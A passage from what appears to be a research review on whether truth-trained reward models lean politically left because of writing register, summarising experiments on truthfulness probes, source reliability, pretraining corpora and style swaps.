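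The size of the real effect depends on the views expressed in texts, not the views their writers hold. A news reporter may vote Democratic and still write stories that take no position, and most academic articles have nothing to do with party politics. Such texts would add to the formal register without attaching a stance to it. Judges, business economists and military officers also write formally, and they don't all lean the same way. The political leanings of professors and journalists therefore indicate the likely direction of the effect in American text, but not its size.

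The effect would appear in the TwinViews statements if GPT-3.5 imitated professors and columnists when writing the left-leaning ones and more casual writers when writing the right-leaning ones. The few printed pairs show no obvious sign of this.

The lean could also arise even if the wording of the statements makes no difference. In the invented collection, 75% of the formal texts lean left, compared with 50% of the casual ones. A base model trained on this collection might associate left-leaning opinions themselves with writers of formal prose, and could then score such opinions higher even in casual wording. In the formula, that would increase a, the points for a left-leaning stance, and leave the contribution of register at zero. Register would have helped form the association during pretraining, but rewriting the political statements in another register would not remove the lean.

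## How pretraining could teach a model to recognise a reliable source

The pretraining account is right only if base models group sources by reliability and use register as one sign of which group a text belongs to. Several experiments suggest that models do group sources this way, but none has shown that they use register as a sign, or that they apply what they have learned about factual sources to political opinions.

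### The persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues write the persona hypothesis as a process with two steps. A persona, or group of similar sources, gives rise to individual sources, which they call agents, and each agent produces statements:

agent ~ p(agent | persona)

statement ~ p(statement | agent)

To predict text well, a model has to run these steps in reverse, inferring from the opening words what kind of source is writing. It then predicts what such a source would write next. The hypothesis is that a model represents internally whether the source belongs to a truthful group and continues the text accordingly. It is also that the model can do this only if the truthful sources in its training text share features, such as formality or agreement with certain facts.

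If a model treats formality as a sign of reliability, the effect should depend on what else the model knows. Nobody has measured how much of the true and false text in pretraining data is formal, but suppose 60% of the true sentences are, and 40% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, formal wording then multiplies the odds that a sentence is true by 60/40 = 1.5. A claim the model would otherwise rate as 99% likely to be true rises only to 99.3%, but one it would rate at 50% rises to 60%. Most political opinions have no agreed truth value, so they are more like the second claim. Register could therefore noticeably change how a model scores a statement about paid family leave while barely affecting how it judges science answers.

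### Truthful answers in Alpaca

Joshi and colleagues tested the first part of the hypothesis on Alpaca, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They gave it questions from TruthfulQA, recorded its internal representation of each question, and had an automatic judge label each answer as truthful or untruthful. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal values, to predict the label from the representation of the question alone.

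The best probe reached an F1 of about 65%. Guessing each label in proportion to its frequency would score about 52%, assuming that Alpaca answered 39% of the questions truthfully, as it did in a later test. The probe's predictions improved only slightly when it was also given the finished answer.

Since the question contains no answer, Joshi and colleagues think the probe responds to the question's style or to a false assumption in it. Either could indicate what kind of source would ask the question. But the probe might also have detected which questions Alpaca found difficult, which would require no persona. The researchers checked that the probe wasn't just relying on topic. It beat guessing in five of the six largest categories of question, but this doesn't rule out differences in difficulty within a category.

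In a second experiment, they fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 20%. The questions concern unrelated misconceptions, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality gives no information about, say, the climate. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on untruthful answers and on two ordinary question sets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. They also tested every version on misconceptions from a different benchmark, BigBench. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers:

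| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BigBench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers almost doubled its share of truthful answers, while fine-tuning it on ordinary questions didn't raise that share at all. The gain therefore didn't come from training on the question-and-answer format. It was nearly as large when the researchers left an entire category, such as stereotypes or conspiracies, out of the training data, and a fifth of the data worked as well as four-fifths. Teaching the model new facts would presumably take more examples, so these results suggest that fine-tuning selects something the model has already learned.

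The gain from truthful fine-tuning might come only from TruthfulQA's negation cue, since a model could raise its score by learning to deny more. On the BigBench test, which was meant to guard against this, the gain was only 5 points, and each figure had a margin of error of more than 10 points. The fall from 54% to 31% after untruthful fine-tuning is much too large to dismiss as noise. So there is better evidence that an untruthful group carries over to a new benchmark than that a truthful one does. This may be enough for a reward model, which could lower the scores of texts that resemble unreliable sources.

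### Arithmetic with truthful and untruthful agents

To test the second part of the hypothesis, which concerns the pretraining text, Joshi and colleagues built a miniature version of that text that they could control. In it, invented agents wrote equations using invented operators, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. If an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, for example, applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Every equation began with a token naming the agent. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents used it at most 20% of the time.

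The researchers trained small models from scratch on equations by seven agents, A to G. Agents A, B and C used all four operators, while D to G used only the first three. After training, the researchers examined how the models completed equations in which D to G used the fourth operator.

In one version of the data, A and B were truthful on every operator and C was untruthful on every operator, so truthful agents formed a group. The model then predicted that G, which had been truthful on three operators, would be truthful on the fourth, and that D, which had been untruthful on three, would be untruthful on the fourth. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap. The data still included the true meaning of every operator, but no agent was truthful on all of them. The model predicted that G would be untruthful on the fourth operator, because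 the agent most like G had been.

Joshi and colleagues also found that the model computed both answers before choosing one. For agent G, a probe recovered the truthful answer from the model's internal values 100% of the time and the untruthful answer 79% of the time. A similar probe for the answer to an unrelated operation was right much less often. If large models work the same way, truth training only has to change which answer the model selects. This would explain why so little data was enough for Alpaca.

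The experiment shows that a model can learn to group truthful agents together and apply that grouping to new subjects. But these agents had no writing style, so the model identified them by name and grouped them by what they claimed. The persona hypothesis could therefore be correct even if the style explanation is false, because a model could link political opinions to the truthful group in the same way. If the sources that get vaccines and evolution right also tend to express left-leaning views, a model could come to treat those views as typical of truthful sources, however they are worded.

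Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show only that some features separate truthful sources from others. They don't know "the nature of these latent features (and whether they are spurious)". One possibility they mention is that the model learned from the small number of statements that fact-checking websites label as true or false, which would involve neither style nor a group of like-minded sources.

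### Learning to trust a tagged source

Work on Pythia, the model family that Fulay and colleagues later used, shows that a model can also learn to trust a marker of reliability. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the names of famous people with random strings, called aliases. They then wrote definitions consisting of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were also random strings, so they initially meant nothing to the model.

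In the first round, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was fine-tuned on these definitions along with separate questions and answers about the aliases. One tag always marked definitions that agreed with the answers, and the other always marked definitions that contradicted them. The second round contained only definitions of new aliases, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the two tags differently. Afterwards, the model still answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag, by a small but statistically clear margin.

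The researchers then made the tags imperfect. When a tag was correct 95% of the time, the model relied on it more than on whether a definition agreed with the answers. It absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag better than true definitions with the unreliable one. If the style explanation is right, models make the same kind of error with register, giving more weight to a style that usually accompanies truth than to whether the individual statement is true.

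However, when the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and it didn't happen when they combined the two rounds into one. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to distrust the unreliable tag.

This experiment also differs from the situation the pretraining account describes. A tag is a fixed string that identifies its source perfectly, whereas a register depends on how often certain features occur, and a 13-word statement gives little evidence of that. The experiment used only artificial data, and it measured how much a model learns from a text, while a reward model has to score a text that someone else has written.

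The effect first became noticeable in Pythia at 1 billion parameters, but Fulay and colleagues' smallest model, with only 160 million, leaned left on at least three of the four datasets. One might not expect this in so small a model if the lean depended on this kind of learned trust. However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute the threshold partly to small models not knowing facts about famous people. They also found a weak version of the effect in a much smaller network that they trained from scratch on a number task.

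### Signals of truth and changes of wording

If register helps a base model recognise truth, the model's internal signal of truth should change with a statement's wording. Researchers have long disagreed about how general this signal is. Some found that a probe trained to separate true from false statements on one subject also works on other subjects, while others found that it fails as soon as the task changes.

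Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both groups are right, because a model contains many such signals, some general and some narrow. They tested probes on five kinds of truth: by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, and as a description of ethical behaviour. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others, but those probes scored only about 0.55 on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data did well on all of it, so a general signal did exist.

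None of these tests reworded a statement, so they provide little evidence about register. The ethics result is more relevant here, because a probe that learned from plain facts also gave high scores to statements describing conduct that people generally approve of. One of the "true" ethical statements, for example, is "I told the jury the correct information". A truth-trained model might likewise prefer the political side whose statements sound more like approved conduct. That preference would come from what the statements claim, so register would not be needed to explain it.

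Ying and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these signals by adding them to the internal values of a smaller Llama model while it assessed correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. On average, the narrow signals raised the odds of the correct answer relative to the incorrect one by about 5%, while the most general signal lowered them by about 7%. So the general signal may be readable from the model's internal values without contributing to its answers. A reward model can still use such a signal, because its added scoring layer can use any signal that separates the training pairs.

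Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, did change the wording. They altered true and false statements by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, by rearranging them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or by translating them into French or Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar the result was to a model, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(word | preceding words))

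Here N is the number of words or word fragments in the statement. If a model assigns the words of a three-word statement probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is 0.01^(−1/3), or about 4.6. Less expected wording gives a higher perplexity.

Probes of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model almost perfectly separated true from false in simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals, scoring at least 0.96. The scores fell steadily as typing errors and changes to punctuation and word order made the statements less familiar. Other datasets and models showed the same tendency to different degrees. Translating the statements lowered the scores even more, although it hardly raised perplexity. Not every change of wording mattered, since negating the statements made no difference to one type of probe.

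Haller and colleagues conclude that models judge truth partly by a superficial resemblance to their training text. This sounds like support for the style explanation, but the experiment measured something else. Suppose a probe's score is

score = t × truth + b × register

where truth is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and register is 1 for text that sounds like a reliable source and 0 for text that does not. The style explanation needs b to be positive, so that the same claim scores higher in the right register. Haller and colleagues tested whether t shrinks when the wording is odd. Within each of their tests, every statement had undergone the same kind of change and the probe had trained on statements changed in the same way, so b would have added about the same amount to true and false statements alike. Their results are compatible with any value of b, including zero.

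A typing error in a statement can also obscure the name of its subject, which would make the statement harder to judge for reasons unrelated to register. The researchers acknowledge that their changes are artificial. They would have preferred natural rewordings, but these are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning.

### Quality filters and registers

Whether a base model can learn to link register with reliability also depends on its pretraining text, and developers often run web pages through a quality filter before including them. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. The classifier uses short word sequences to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular online articles from a random sample of the web, so in effect it learns to recognise what respected sources sound like.

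The researchers applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 percentage points, and doubling its length raised the score by about 9. Subject mattered more, with pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than pieces about food.

Schools in urban, wealthy and well-educated areas received higher scores, as did schools in counties that leaned Democratic. This is probably the closest evidence in the literature for the second link of the style explanation, since a classifier that was not trained to detect political lean gave higher scores to text from more left-leaning places. But the political result is a simple correlation, and cities and universities could account for it. The main analysis, which included education, home values and rural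 population but not votes, explained only about 14% of the variation in scores between schools. A student newspaper's location is also a poor guide to the political stance of its articles.

When the researchers gave the filter news from outlets with high and low ratings for factual accuracy, it scored the two about equally. This agrees with the research on fake news and scientific fraud, in which register was little help in judging whether a text was accurate. Because such a filter removes casual text and keeps polished but inaccurate news, it may make a base model less likely to learn the association between formal wording and truth that the pretraining account relies on.

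A filter of this kind changes the mixture of registers, which affects what a model learns. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical models of 1.7 billion parameters, each on web pages from one register, and gave them standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Among models trained on a single main register or subregister, those trained only on descriptions of people and things, or only on instructions, did best. The model trained only on opinion pieces and similar texts came fourth. The one trained only on news was among the worst, although it did better on a broad test of school and professional subjects.

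If registers of reliable sources made better training text, news should have done well and opinion badly. But the tests covered skills such as physical common sense and sentence completion. None measured truthfulness or political stance, so they don't show whether any model had learned to connect a register with reliability.

The study does show that registers are easy to recognise in web text and that each is plentiful. Its collection contained about 404 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of news and 314 billion of discussion forums. Casual writing is therefore familiar to a base model, unlike Yoda's word order. This is another reason not to equate resembling the training text with sounding reliable.

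The single-register models could also help test the pretraining account. A model pretrained only on instructions has had little opportunity to learn that encyclopedic wording tends to come from accurate sources. If, after training on true and false statements, it leaned left as strongly as a model pretrained on the whole web, the lean would be unlikely to come from a learned contrast between registers.

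### Political content in the pretraining text

The corpora also contain more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found this in every corpus they sampled. They used language models to classify documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, after checking the classifiers against human judgements. In The Pile, which was used to train Pythia, 4.46% of the sampled documents leaned left and 1.75% leaned right, a ratio of 2.55 to 1. The true ratio may be higher, since the classifier missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones.

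Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in each corpus with those of the model trained on it, across eight policy areas. The correlation averaged 0.88 across all model-corpus pairs. For Pythia it was 0.66, but with only eight points and many invalid answers, the plausible range ran from slightly below zero to 0.93. Even the strong correlations can't establish that the text caused the models' positions.

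If exposure to left-leaning text were enough to explain the lean of truth-trained models, it should be strongest on topics where such text is most dominant. One can check this roughly by setting the counts for The Pile beside the topic results from Fulay and colleagues' regression. The pairing of policy areas with topics is approximate:

| Policy area in The Pile | Documents taking the left's side, among those taking a side | Related TwinViews topic | Score gap, right minus left |
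|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 77% | Renewable energy | −0.111 |
| Minority rights and gender equality | 75% | LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 |
| Budget cuts and spending restraint | 73% | Taxation | +0.031 |
| Social welfare | 68% | Healthcare | +0.017 |
| Policing and criminal justice | 58% | Death penalty | +0.151 |
| Limits on immigration | 54% | Immigration | −0.101 |

The first two rows fit, and the death penalty fits partly, since it belongs to an area where the left's majority is small. But The Pile is almost evenly divided on immigration, where the reward models clearly lean left. It also strongly favours the left on public spending, yet the reward models lean slightly right on the related topic of taxation. When Ceron and colleagues tested the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, its answers slightly favoured limits on immigration. So the amount of text on each side alone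 does not explain the pattern, and truth training probably draws on something more specific than the base model's usual opinions.

A left-leaning majority matters to the style explanation only if it is larger in formal registers than in casual ones. A check by Ceron and colleagues hints that it is larger in at least one edited register, news. In three corpora that record web addresses, they counted documents from 94 popular American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents, while left-leaning documents made up 62% to 69% of all documents that leaned either way. However, they labelled whole outlets, not individual articles, and 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning. They also left out The Pile, which has no web addresses.

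Measuring p_L and p_R directly would be fairly simple. The web collection that Myntti and colleagues used already has an automatic register label for each document, and Ceron and colleagues' classifier could add a political one. Counting the combinations would give p_L and p_R for a very large amount of real text. A large gap between the two would mean that a base model could have learned to associate left-leaning opinions with the registers of reliable sources. Testing whether it had, and whether wording alone could then raise a statement's score, would require changing a statement's register while keeping its claim the same.

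## Experiments that change the style and keep the claim

A style swap compares versions of a text that make the same claim in different registers. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published one that scores political statements with a truth-trained model. But researchers have used style swaps to test how models rank answers, weigh evidence and judge news, and others have changed the named source of a claim but kept its wording.

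### What a style swap measures

The four sentences on the minimum wage near the beginning show what a full swap requires, since they cross two stances with two registers. A model's score for such sentences can be written as

score = constant + a × left + b × formal + c × left × formal

Here "left" is 1 for a left-leaning sentence and 0 for a right-leaning one, and "formal" is 1 for the register of a policy brief and 0 for casual talk. As before, a is the value of a left-leaning stance and b the value of the register. The new term, c, is the extra amount that formal wording earns when the stance is left-leaning. Suppose the scores are:

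| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Right-leaning | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Then a is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, b is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and c is (1.0 − 0.5) − (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.2. Formal wording adds 0.3 points to the right-leaning sentence and 0.5 to the left-leaning one.

An experiment needs all four cells to find all three numbers. TwinViews has one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement per pair, in whatever register GPT-3.5 used, so it can't separate the three numbers. If a researcher rewrites texts on only one side, the result is either b or b + c, and the researcher can't tell which.

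### Value positions crossed with four styles

The closest existing design comes from Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*. They took 24 questions that people had put to chatbots, such as "Should I believe in God?", and matched each with a statement from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about beliefs. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each question, leaning towards opposite sides of the statement. The team then had the answers rewritten in contrasting versions of four styles:

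| Style | Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose or concise | Words per answer | 217.9 | 49.1 |
| Hard or easy to read | Flesch-Kincaid grade | 21.9 | 10.8 |
| Confident or tentative | Rate of hedging words | 0.003 | 0.069 |
| Warm or cold | Positive sentiment, up to 1 | 0.971 | 0.701 |

Two of these styles are close to the register of a reliable source. The instructions specify a "formal academic or professional register" for the hard-to-read version and "bureaucratic, and institutional language" for the cold version.

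Six models chose one answer from each pair. Two were Skywork reward models, trained on preferences, and four were general language models prompted to act as judges. When the models had no information about the user, they tended to choose answers that were colder, harder to read and longer, though Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise ones. In their discussion, Ghate and colleagues report the preference for cold and difficult text in only "some" of the models.

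The paper's results section names only GPT-4.1-Mini as favouring confident answers, but its discussion says that five of the six models leaned towards verbose and confident ones. Five is the right count for verbosity, where Gemini is the exception, so the discussion may have combined the two results. It is therefore uncertain whether any model besides GPT-4.1-Mini favours confident wording.

The models also favoured secular answers over traditional ones. They tended to choose the answer that gave God less importance, showed less national pride or asked for less respect for authority.

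Style can't explain this preference in the way it might explain the left lean on TwinViews, because the design balances the four styles across the value positions. For each contrast of style, the secular and traditional answers met in four combinations: both in the first version, both in the second, and one in each, both ways round. Suppose a secular position is worth a points and a formal style b points. Using the function σ from the training formula, the average probability of choosing the secular answer is

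[σ(a) + σ(a) + σ(a + b) + σ(a − b)] / 4

If a is zero, this is 50% however large b is, because the two mixed pairs offset each other. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, it is 61%. A strong preference for formal text can dilute a preference for secular answers, but it can't create one. In the formula for the left lean, this corresponds to p_L − p_R = 0, so the remaining lean is a.

This is the best available evidence that reward models and model judges can favour one set of values independently of register. It counts against the idea that style explains every such lean. But the experiment varied and balanced only four styles, and the answers could differ in other ways.

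In one printed pair, the more secular answer to the question about God mentions both people who find guidance in faith and people who find fulfilment without it, while the more religious answer dwells on the comfort and purpose that faith can bring. A model that rewards even-handed answers would choose the first, whether or not it favoured secular values. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that on some issues, such as abortion, one answer takes a side while the other is just more neutral. If the secular answer were more often the neutral one, that would add to the apparent preference for secular values.

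The result also can't be applied directly to the lean of truth-trained models. None of the six models was trained on truth alone, and in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, the truth-trained and preference-trained models leaned left on somewhat different topics. Being secular is also different from leaning left. The ten survey items behind the main result cover topics such as God, national pride, abortion and trust in other people, but not taxes or labour unions, on which the truth-trained models leaned in opposite directions. The six models also disagreed with one another on abortion and homosexuality, two of the more politically charged items.

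The rewriting did not always keep the claim, which weakens the evidence that models prefer certain styles. The rewriting model was told to preserve the exact meaning, but also to give the verbose version more examples, supporting details and background. A model that chooses the longer answer might therefore be choosing it for the extra evidence. For the confident version, the rewriting model was told to present arguments as established facts, which makes the claims stronger. Three annotators judged 200 of the texts, and 98.6% of their ratings were acceptable, but they checked each text's stance, style, quality and relevance, not whether two versions made the same claims. Of the four contrasts, reading difficulty is probably the least affected by changes in content.

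In another test, Ghate and colleagues gave the models a description of a user's values and preferred styles, then offered one answer that matched the values and another that matched the style. The models chose the answer that matched the style more often, by 33 percentage points on average. They were trying to satisfy a described user, so this doesn't mean that b is larger than a. It suggests that they recognise a requested style more easily than the relevant statement among some 200 about a person's values. However, the preference for style persisted when the description contained only four statements of each kind.

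### Whether formal wording makes a claim more convincing

Several experiments measure whether a text changes a model's answer to a factual question. This tests judgments of truth more closely than asking which answer is better.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested older models on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They collected real web paragraphs supporting "yes" or "no", gave a model one from each side, and told it to answer using only those texts. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

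Reading difficulty did not correlate with win rate in any of the five models. Wan and colleagues then had a language model edit the "yes" paragraphs, for instance by adding scientific references, making them sound more objective or using more technical language. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the style changes either had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. Stating at the top that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

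This is awkward for the pretraining account, especially since the model has no firm answer of its own to a contentious question. One possible reply is that an objective rewrite states its conclusion less plainly. Adding one sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious did raise the win rate, so vagueness may have cancelled out any gain from the register of the style edits. Wan and colleagues did not test for this.

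Later work did find effects of style, but the models did not consistently favour one style. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model write false evidence in six styles. They showed it to models that could answer the test questions correctly without it. Some questions needed only one fact, such as a person's birthplace, while others needed a chain of facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director.

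On the one-fact questions, false texts styled as Wikipedia entries or scientific references misled the models most. On the chained questions, false texts styled as news reports or written in confident language misled them most. Peng and colleagues conclude that formal, objective wording is more dangerous when a model only has to match a fact, and that narrative, subjective wording is more dangerous when it has to reason, but they don't establish why. The differences may be smaller than they look, because the team adjusted the plotted results to make the contrast easier to see. On one-fact questions, every model kept to its correct answer less than 20% of the time after reading a false text, so the models usually adopted the false claim anyway.

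Peng and colleagues group news reports with blogs and confident language. Biber's Dimension 1 places news reports near academic prose because both are dense with nouns, though they differ on other dimensions, such as the one for narrative. A model could therefore respond to scientific and journalistic wording in opposite ways, so the two may not form a single reliable register, even though people associate both with reliability.

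A third experiment keeps the claim more strictly constant. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 facts, replaced each with a falsehood such as London being the capital of France, and used fixed templates to express each falsehood in 19 ways. They showed these statements to 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They counted a model as persuaded only if it then both affirmed the falsehood and denied the fact.

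Averaged over the models, a formal tone ("The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London") was among the most persuasive forms. Appeals to an authority also worked well, and weak wording such as "might be" worked poorly. These results are what one would expect if models had learned what a reliable source sounds like. But commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were also highly persuasive, and so was the tone people use with small children ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London").

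Child-directed speech doesn't sound like an encyclopedia, so something other than the sound of reliability must account for that result. One possible explanation is that commands and child-directed speech both present the claim as something to be learned rather than questioned. If so, the same quality could explain part of the success of formal wording. The weak forms are less informative about style, because "might be" makes a different claim from "is".

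### Gossip rewritten as hard news

The experiments so far measure a model's judgement of truth only through its answers to questions. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked models directly whether articles were real or fake. The main comparison used only real articles from one collection, of which 1,421 were entertainment gossip and 379 were hard news, such as reports of court cases. GPT-5.2 wrongly labelled 20.9% of the gossip and 12.1% of the hard news as fake, and the figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no clear difference between the two genres.

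Gossip is vivid and personal, while hard news is impersonal and attributes what it reports to sources, so register was an obvious suspect. Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the real gossip articles as hard news. If style had caused the extra errors, the rewriting should have removed most of them:

| Model | Labelled fake before | Labelled fake after | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
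| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 of 50 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 of 50 (22%) | 16 of 50 (32%) | 2 | 7 |

The rewriting did not help either model overall, and GPT-5.2 made more errors than before. This is evidence against a strong effect of register on judgements of truth, though the numbers are small. GPT-5.2 changed its verdict on nine articles, with the changes split seven to two. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. Verdicts also vary between runs with the same prompt and settings. When Lai later resubmitted 249 gossip articles that DeepSeek had labelled fake, DeepSeek labelled 94 of them real.

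The test could easily have missed a real effect. At the rates in the main comparison, DeepSeek would wrongly flag about nine of 50 gossip articles and four of 50 hard-news articles. Even if register explained the whole gap, the rewriting should correct DeepSeek's verdict on only about five articles.

Besides changing the register, the rewriting shortened the articles from an average of 231 words to 139 and removed about half of the people, places and organisations they had named. Lai read ten of the rewrites and judged that nine preserved the key facts. But an article with fewer names gives a reader less to check, and Jayson Blair's true stories were denser than his fabricated ones. The lost detail could therefore make a true story look invented and cancel any benefit from the hard-news register.

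The rewrites were also machine-written, which may itself matter. Lai cites work by Su and colleagues in which fake-news detectors labelled real articles as fake after a language model had paraphrased them. Wu, Guo and Hooi, whom Lai also cites, found that rewriting fake news in the style of reputable outlets cut detectors' F1 scores by up to 38%. This is some evidence that a respectable style can help a false article evade detection, even though it did not help the true articles here.

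Subject matter probably explains some of the distrust. Lai read the reasons that DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 gave for 85 of their errors. About a third treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify, about a quarter dismissed entertainment journalism as unreliable, and another 7% did both. Rewriting an article in sober prose does not change its subject matter. Telling DeepSeek to act as an entertainment-news fact-checker corrected 77 of 155 errors with the articles unchanged, but a similar instruction had little effect on GPT-5.2.

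If models can rate gossip as less likely to be true because of its subject, they could also favour one side's political opinions because of what they are about, and rewording those opinions would make little difference.

### Named sources with the style removed

The pretraining account assumes that models treat some sources as more reliable than others. One way to test this is to name the source and remove the style. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026; not the Schuster who studied FEVER) did this with plain tables of facts about invented people, places and products. Two tables disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between them. Because the facts were invented, the model couldn't know the right answer.

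The team first recorded the probability that the model gave to table A's answer when neither table had a source. They then attributed the tables to different sources and recorded it again:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

If the probability rises from 0.55 to 0.80 when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the preference is 0.25. Subtracting the initial probability removes any bias toward the answer itself, and presenting every pair in both orders controls for a tendency to choose the first table.

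All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one without. Eleven of them ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. Across all the models, government ranked first, then newspapers, then individuals of either kind. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, but academic titles made little difference. The names of the agencies and newspapers were also invented, so the models weren't relying on the reputation or politics of any particular outlet.

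This supports the part of the pretraining account in which models distinguish kinds of source by reliability, but not the part about register. A label such as "Civil Registry" states the kind of institution that supplied the information, whereas register only suggests it. For the account to work, a model would have to recognise the institution from a sentence's wording and then treat the sentence as equally reliable. The experiment isn't designed to test either step.

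Repetition alone could outweigh even an explicit source label. When Schuster and colleagues repeated a social media user's table, all the models switched to preferring it over the government's, although the repetition came from the same user and added no information. Register is presumably a weaker cue than a label, so other features of a text could outweigh it too.

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) had six language models rate the credibility of New-Age statements that sound profound but mean nothing. Guan attributed the statements to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. Guan then kept the sentence frames but replaced the New-Age terms with physics terms, such as "entropy" and "decoherence". The new versions were just as meaningless, so the rewording changed the vocabulary without adding a real scientific claim.

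The models answered both as themselves and in the role of people from an earlier survey. The table summarises the gap between the two speakers, which is the scientist's rating minus the spiritual leader's on a seven-point scale:

| Models answered | Wording | Average gap | Range across models | Models that rated the scientist higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In role | New-Age | −0.33 | −0.84 to −0.02 | 0 of 6 |
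| In role | Physics | +0.96 | +0.33 to +1.61 | 6 of 6 |
| As themselves | New-Age | −2.01 | −4.60 to −0.53 | 0 of 6 |
| As themselves | Physics | +0.40 | −0.46 to +1.02 | 4 of 6 |

People in the original survey rated the scientist 0.64 points higher on the New-Age statements. The models rated the spiritual leader higher or the two almost equally, but mostly rated the scientist higher when the words came from physics. Guan concludes that the models' ratings depend on how well the speaker fits the language rather than on scientific authority in general.

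Comparing the two wordings from the same speaker is the most useful test of the style explanation. Scientific vocabulary lowered the spiritual leader's rating for every model, both in role and as itself, by between 0.40 and 4.60 points. It raised the scientist's rating by at most 0.89 points, and not in every case. A fixed bonus for scientific vocabulary would have raised both speakers' ratings. On average, the leader lost more than the scientist gained, so scientific vocabulary made these statements less credible overall.

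Each wording had only two statements, so other phrasings might give different results. But the result suggests that b may not be a single number that applies to every text. The result resembles a large c, with the speaker in place of the stance.

Political statements in TwinViews have no named speaker, but a model could infer a likely speaker from the stance. If it had learned to expect left-leaning opinions from professors and right-leaning ones from people talking casually, formal wording would fit the left-leaning statements better and raise their scores more. A left lean could then arise even if both sides used formal wording equally often. No published experiment tests this.

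### Why the results disagree

The experiments gave the models different tasks, and their rewriting changed different things besides style:

| Experiment | The model's task | What else the rewriting changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ghate and colleagues | Choose the better of two answers | Longer versions gained detail, and confident ones made stronger claims |
| Wan and colleagues | Answer "yes" or "no" from two conflicting texts | Some edits recast the whole paragraph |
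| Peng and colleagues | Answer a question after reading a false text | A language model recast a text of about 500 words |
| Du and colleagues | Confirm or deny a fact after reading a falsehood | Little in the formal versions, but hedges weakened the claim |
| Lai | Label an article real or fake | Articles became 40% shorter and lost about half their names |
| Guan | Rate a statement's credibility | One set of meaningless terms replaced another |

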